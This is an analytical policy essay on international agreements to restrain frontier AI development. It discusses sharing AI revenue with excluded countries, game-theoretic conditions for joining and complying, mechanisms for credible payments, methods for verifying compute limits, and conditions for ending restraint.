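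Countries lose control of genetic data in much the same way once someone publishes them, but with AI the countries that lose control are the ones offering the benefit. A model also becomes outdated within months, while a useful gene may keep its value for decades. Frontier states can therefore regain some leverage by building a better model, but restraint would limit their ability to do so.

When genetic sequences became freely available, governments asked companies for a share of their revenue instead of a fee for access. The Cali Fund's $7,085 suggests that voluntary payments raise little money. Sharing revenue still suits AI fairly well, because a country can copy a model but can't get withheld payments that way.

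### Sharing the money

Money is the most flexible benefit. A government could spend it on computing power, teachers or malaria nets, and the payment adds nothing directly to anyone's ability to build a dangerous model. Frontier states that pay in instalments can also stop paying. Money is less useful to countries that want their own AI industry or a say in the rules, because a payment doesn't give them a vote or get them chips that the seller refuses to export.

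The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed a very high threshold, such as a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A trust or an international body could then distribute the money.

Suppose world output were $120 trillion and the threshold were 1% of it, or $1.2 trillion. If a company had promised 20% of any profit above the threshold and made $1.5 trillion in profit, it would owe $60 billion. That is about $9 for each of the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China.

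The timing is clever because a company that expects never to earn such profits gives up almost nothing by signing, and its promise could be legally binding long before the money exists. But the clause provides no money in the meantime, and shareholders who were close to making a fortune would have strong reasons to escape it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was planning to drop that arrangement to attract more investment.

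The clause is also a poor reward for restraint. It pays only if AI makes a company extraordinarily rich, and a limit strict enough to prevent the most powerful systems might well prevent profits that large. Excluded countries would then get nothing from the clause, even though they had helped enforce the limit.

A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would rise if AI took over more of the economy, which would insure poorer countries against being left behind. But shareholders usually want growth. If an international fund held $10 billion of AI shares and loosening a limit on training would double their value, every country with a stake in the fund would have a reason to vote to loosen it.

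A tax is simpler, because frontier states already collect taxes from their own companies. They could tax AI firms and pass the money to a global fund. Every company would have to pay, which would avoid the Cali Fund's weakness. But a tax would be politically difficult, because legislators would have to send money abroad that their own voters could use, and most rich countries already miss the UN's foreign aid target.

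### What a share of AI revenue would come to

At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue, every $100 billion in annual AI sales would yield $100 million. Shared among 6.5 billion people, that is about 1.5 cents per person a year.

The table shows what higher rates and larger sales would bring in.

| Revenue per year | 0.1% levy | 1% levy | 10% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million (1.5 cents a head) | $1 billion (15 cents) | $10 billion ($1.54) |
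| $1 trillion | $1 billion (15 cents) | $10 billion ($1.54) | $100 billion ($15.38) |

None of these sums would transform anyone's life if everyone got an equal share. Even $10 per person would require a 1% levy on $6.5 trillion of revenue. Concentrating the money on the poorest people would give each of them more. A 10% levy on $100 billion of sales would raise $10 billion, or about $14 a year for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

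A 10% levy on revenue may also be more than a company can pay. A company that kept 5% of its revenue as profit, for example, would owe twice its profit. A levy on profit would avoid this problem but might raise nothing, because developers can spend everything they earn on the next model.

The money looks more useful as payment for cooperation. A 1% levy on $100 billion of sales would raise $1 billion a year, about three times the annual budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund for 2024–26. That fund covers the extra cost of complying with the treaty and does not try to share the chemical industry's profits. An AI fund could likewise pay for chip registers and inspectors, and compensate countries for business lost by turning away unlawful data centres. For those purposes $1 billion a year would be a serious sum, though it would fall well short of the fair share of AI's gains that many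 excluded countries want.

### Would restraint shrink the revenue?

A delay of a few weeks would make little difference, but a long cap on training would probably matter. Companies could keep selling existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose. But Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new level of performance only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. With no new levels to sell, a company whose prices fell to a thirteenth in a year would need to sell 13 times as much to keep its revenue steady.

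Other effects of the cap would support profits. Limits on AI research would slow the fall in costs, and a ban on publishing dangerous models would protect companies from some competition from free models. Developers would also spend less on training, and Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that a single frontier training run could need $1 billion of compute by 2027. Profits could therefore hold up for a time even if sales fell, particularly for companies with many existing customers.

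Suppose AI revenue would grow from $100 billion to $200 billion a year without a cap but stays at $100 billion with one. At a 1% levy, recipients would get $1 billion a year less with the cap, or about 15 cents less per person. That loss is small if the cap prevents a catastrophe. But a finance minister whose budget depends on the levy will see the lost revenue every year and may never see evidence that the cap prevented a catastrophe.

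Fixed contributions from governments, like those to the ozone treaty's fund, would remove that reason to want looser limits. Frontier states could recover the cost from their companies however they liked. But their contributions would be largest relative to those companies' earnings when the limit was reducing sales, which is also when their legislatures would be least willing to pay.

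## How could both sides be held to the bargain?

Either side could break the bargain. A frontier state's legislature might stop paying when AI sales fall, or an excluded country might take the money while hiding chips. Two simple conditions give the smallest benefit that would persuade an excluded country to join and the largest that a frontier state would be willing to keep paying. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and do not estimate any real country's interests.

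### When an excluded country joins

A country that joins gets the benefits reserved for members, worth b. Its joining also makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, for example because inspectors can now look for hidden chips there. If joining lowers the risk by p, and the country would lose L in a catastrophe, this is worth pL to it. The country also avoids s, the penalty that members impose on outsiders. It gives up g, its gain from staying out, such as income from data centres that serve developers evading the limits. It joins if

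b + pL + s ≥ g

| Case | b | pL | s | Total | g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | Stays out |
| Larger benefit | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.1 | 4 | Joins |
| Small benefit, heavier penalty | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.1 | 4 | Joins |
| Small benefit, country with many chips | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Joins |

L is 1,000 throughout. For most countries in the table, joining lowers the risk by 0.0001, so pL is only 0.1. The country with many chips lowers it by 0.002, though such a country would probably also gain more from staying out.

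Suppose the whole agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 50 to the country. The country would get 49.9 of that even if it stayed out, because a catastrophe that other countries prevent does not happen to outsiders either. Joining would add only the remaining 0.1, while staying out gains it 4. A government can therefore be very afraid of superintelligence and still stay out, which is a problem for Scher and colleagues' expectation that fear will bring most countries in.

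Economists found the same problem in environmental treaties. In their standard models, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that typically only two or three countries join unless there is some further reward for joining. Researchers have studied remedies including payments, links to other issues, punishments and ratification thresholds. Grabisch and colleagues also give an example in which charging countries for leaving makes a larger coalition stable.

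A ratification threshold works by increasing p. If the agreement took effect only once countries with 95% of the world's AI chips had joined, a country whose refusal would block it would be deciding about the whole 50. That might persuade Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It would not persuade a country with hardly any chips, because everyone knows the others would go ahead without it. The review also warns against counting signatures, because one model produced large coalitions only by including countries that contributed little to the common good. Similarly, adding a hundred members without chips would change the risk very little.

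Joining is also easier than complying, because a member could collect the benefit and cheat in secret. If inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q, it loses the benefit b and pays the penalty s but keeps the gain g from cheating. It complies if q(b + s) + pL is at least g. Inspectors would have to catch 97.5% of cheats if the benefit were 3, but only 49% if it were 7. A larger benefit can therefore replace some inspections, provided the frontier state can take it away.

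### When a frontier state keeps paying

Now suppose that each year the excluded countries cooperate first and the frontier state pays at the end. Their cooperation is worth v to the state, and the payment costs it c. If the state ever fails to pay, they stop cooperating for good. The state gives next year d times the weight it gives this year, where d is between 0 and 1.

By paying, the state loses c now and gains v − c in every later year, which is worth d(v − c)/(1 − d) to it today. It pays if c is no larger than that, which simplifies to

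c ≤ dv

If cooperation is worth 10 and d is 0.9, the state will give up as much as 9 for it. If d is 0.2, it will give up only 2. The excluded country in the example needed a benefit of 3. If the state must give up 3 to provide that benefit, there is no deal when d is 0.2, even though cooperation is worth more than three times as much.

A patient government can have a low d if it expects to have decisive AI soon, meaning AI that gives it a lasting advantage over everyone else. Once it had such AI, it would not need foreign inspectors, and nobody could punish it for not paying. If it normally gave next year a weight of 0.9 but saw a 78% chance of having decisive AI by then, its d would fall to about 0.2. Other governments can do the same calculation, so a leader's promise to share the gains after it gets decisive AI is worth little to them, however sincere it is. In 2006, the political scientist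 Robert Powell described a similar problem, in which a state about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

More frequent payments help. If decisive AI is equally likely to arrive in any month, a yearly d of 0.2 is a monthly d of about 0.87. A state that paid monthly would then hand over up to 87% of what each month's cooperation was worth. But the excluded countries would also need to be able to stop cooperating within a month.

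Restraint also increases d if it binds the leader. A state that accepts a strict cap on training cannot expect decisive AI next year unless it cheats, so it has more reason to protect the relationship. The milder proposals, which let leaders keep advancing under safety rules, do less to make the promised payments believable.

### Making the promises credible

If the frontier state pays at the start of each year, it gets its 10 units of cooperation soon afterwards, so its low d matters much less. But it now has to trust the excluded country, which could take the money and cheat. The excluded country loses a net 2.9 a year by cooperating, which is the 4 it gives up minus the penalty it avoids and its own small gain in safety. By the same reasoning as before, it goes on cooperating if 2.9 is at most its own d times the benefit. It does not expect decisive AI of its own, so its d might be 0.9,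 and a benefit of 3.3 would then be enough, only a tenth more than the 3 that persuaded it to join. The money still has to come in instalments, because a single large payment fails here as it does in Stafford and Trager's model.

With escrow, neither side has to go first. The frontier state deposits the year's money with a trustee, who releases it to the other country when inspectors confirm that country has complied. The trustee has to be outside both sides' control, which is difficult to arrange. Money held abroad also depends on good relations with the governments that control it, as Russia found in 2022 when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central-bank reserves. A trustee cannot hold profits that no company has made yet, so escrow could secure a fixed payment but not a share of a future windfall.

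Shares in AI companies would entitle their owners to part of any later profits, including a windfall. A government would find it harder to cancel foreigners' shares than to skip an aid payment, since it would have to change company law or openly single out foreign shareholders. But the shareholders would depend on the frontier state's courts and tax laws, and a state whose AI gave it a decisive advantage might not care about its reputation.

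A country could charge a levy on AI services at the point of sale without needing the frontier state to promise any payment. If people in Indonesia bought $2 billion of AI services a year, a 5% levy would raise $100 million, and Indonesia's own tax office would collect it. A country's power would depend on the size of its market, as it would under the sales rule that Love proposes for pandemic medicines. Malawi would therefore get little unless countries pooled the proceeds. Frontier states can also retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A bargain would therefore need frontier states to promise in writing to tolerate the levy.

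Automatic suspension releases one side from its duties, without a vote, when the other breaks its promise. In a simple version, a country could stop chip inspections if a payment owed to it was 60 days late. That would punish the late payer but also make everyone else less safe, including the unpaid country.

Suspending the leader's own AI work would be a better-aimed penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with built-in security processors that let them run only under a current set of rules. The rules expire unless a group of approvers signs an update or extension. If excluded countries held one of the required signatures, they could refuse to sign until they received their share of the benefits. Aarne and Petrie mention that such a veto could give a group leverage to demand a fairer distribution of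 benefits, but would also let it hold the whole system hostage. Chips with expired rules could fall back on a baseline that allowed ordinary use and blocked AI research, although this would be very hard to build.

This is the only mechanism here that could stop a leader before it reaches decisive AI, which is why leaders are unlikely to agree to it. It also needs hardware that rival governments trust, which nobody has built yet.

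Trade penalties increase s. MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft, suggests that members deny chips to non-members, ban imports of their AI services, and restrict their access to materials for making AI hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar proposal, under which countries with certified AI rules would restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack them. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, such penalties would hurt more as membership grew. An import ban would have little effect on a country that exports no AI services, so for most excluded countries the main penalty would be the loss of chips.

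As the table shows, penalties can secure membership as well as benefits can. They usually cost frontier states less, so those states will still be tempted to make threats like those against Malaysia. Excluded countries have no comparable way to punish a frontier state. Only other large economies could do so, and they would have to accept the damage to their own trade.

Instalments paid in advance look like the best starting point. They need no new technology, and they require trusting the side that has less reason to expect it will suddenly be able to abandon its promises.

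### How inspectors could check restraint

The excluded countries also need to know that the frontier states are holding back, and the frontier states need to know it about each other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing and finding hidden ones.

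New chips are the easiest to track, because so few companies make them. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through packaging to a registered data centre. If a manufacturer refused to let its chips be tracked, members could cut off its supplies.

Checking known chips is harder, because the owner will not want a rival to see its models or its customers' data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a solution. Suppose American inspectors are monitoring a Chinese data centre. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips and turn each stretch of it into a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint. The inspectors get only the hashes, which do not reveal the data, and the data centre keeps the full records.

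Later, the inspectors choose some hours at random. The data centre loads the records for those hours into a sealed computer on its own site. The computer confirms that the records match the hashes, checks what the chips were doing and reports only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose. If an operator altered the records after they were hashed, they would no longer match. According to the draft, the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design still needs testing, and rival governments would each want to build part of it themselves.

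A cosmic ray or a software bug can also cause a wrong hash, so a mismatch would not prove cheating. The inspections will deter nobody if operators can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must reveal after each unexplained mismatch.

### What they would miss

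Hidden chips are the biggest gap in verifying restraint. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but only about 15% to specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Governments could find more of them using sales records, informants and their own intelligence agencies.

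Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a data centre of that size would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in three days. A cluster of 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building, would reach it in less than ten months. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres.

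Barnett lists several other gaps. Governments might stockpile chips before the agreement begins, or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. A developer could spread one large training run over many small clusters, each of them legal. Existing models can also become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, and a cap on training would not cover this.

Chip counts would not detect better training methods either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared laboratories. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and limiting medium-sized training runs to approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. It would be much less feasible once AI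 systems did most of the research.

### How much detection is enough?

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation if the attempt is a bad enough gamble. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that are both holding back. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually finds out and races too. Breaking the agreement pays only if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1

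where 1 is the value of continued cooperation. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state needs more than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps its chance below that by giving it only a short head start. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, and a small head start might provide it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that rational states would mainly need to trust each other, and a treaty would rarely need enforcement. Aarne and Petrie's figures support this only for governments that see a high risk or little advantage in winning. An agreement also has to hold for governments that believe they could win safely, which have a strong reason to cheat.

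Monitoring also gets harder the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leader and a follower six months behind who both pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six, because it could put far more computing power into closing the same gap. The leader would then have half as long to find out and respond, so it would need about twice as much monitoring.

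Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds that gain after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last 25.5 months. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the reason for the deadline is convincing. An agreement that limits training while letting chip stocks double every six months will get steadily harder to police. Limiting chip production as well would slow that increase in difficulty.

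### When should restraint end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examined how such an agreement might end. It reviewed eight sets of treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when one member wants to leave.

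Finke used four criteria to judge possible conditions for loosening the limits: how accurately each condition tracks the danger, how easily members can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves to governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent for it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits stay | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
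| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global AI project replaces the race | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety tracks the danger best, but nobody has yet agreed how to measure it. To give governments time to work this out, Finke would have the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening them. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The fastest builders have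 taken roughly that long to build a frontier data centre.

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits for as long as the danger lasted, possibly decades. They suggest lifting them only after researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions. Limits that expired after five years would be easier for governments to accept, but companies and governments would then prepare for a race starting on a known date.

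### Who decides?

Under Finke's plan, the new organisation makes proposals and its members vote on them. But Finke assumes the members are China and the NATO countries, so most excluded countries would have no vote on ending limits they had helped enforce. Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to end limits to the United States and China.

Leaving enforcement to two rivals has its own problems. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. Semafor describes the plan as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In one of the plan's scenes, the two presidents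 settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other.

One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be much better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for something better. The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement. But a government would take a serious risk by putting its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle disagreements. Excluded countries would know even less about when their benefits might stop.

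### What would happen to the benefits?

Finke does not discuss shared benefits, but a fixed end date would make it hard to hold both sides to a deal on them. If the frontier state pays at the end of each year, it has no reason to make the last payment, because it needs no more cooperation. Excluded countries will expect this and will not cooperate in the last year. The state then has no reason to pay the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If the state pays in advance, excluded countries have a reason to cheat in the last year, because no more payments will follow. Putting the final payment in escrow would solve both problems.

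Excluded countries could also lose out if the agreement succeeded. Once AI was safe enough to develop freely, frontier states would no longer need their help and could stop paying, just as the largest profits began. A better bargain would let countries earn a permanent claim over time. A country might receive a small block of shares for each year it complied and keep those shares after the limits ended. This would depend on courts and trustees upholding the claims far into the future.

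If a frontier state left early, the trustee could pay the remaining deposit to the countries that had complied. The deposit would have to cover at least the notice period. If an excluded country left, it could keep what it had earned but would get nothing more. It should also lose its chips, because otherwise a country could join just to get them and then leave. MIRI would give a departing country 12 months to help put its large chip clusters out of use. That would work poorly with Finke's four months' notice, because the country would be free of the limits eight months before it had to finish dismantling the clusters.
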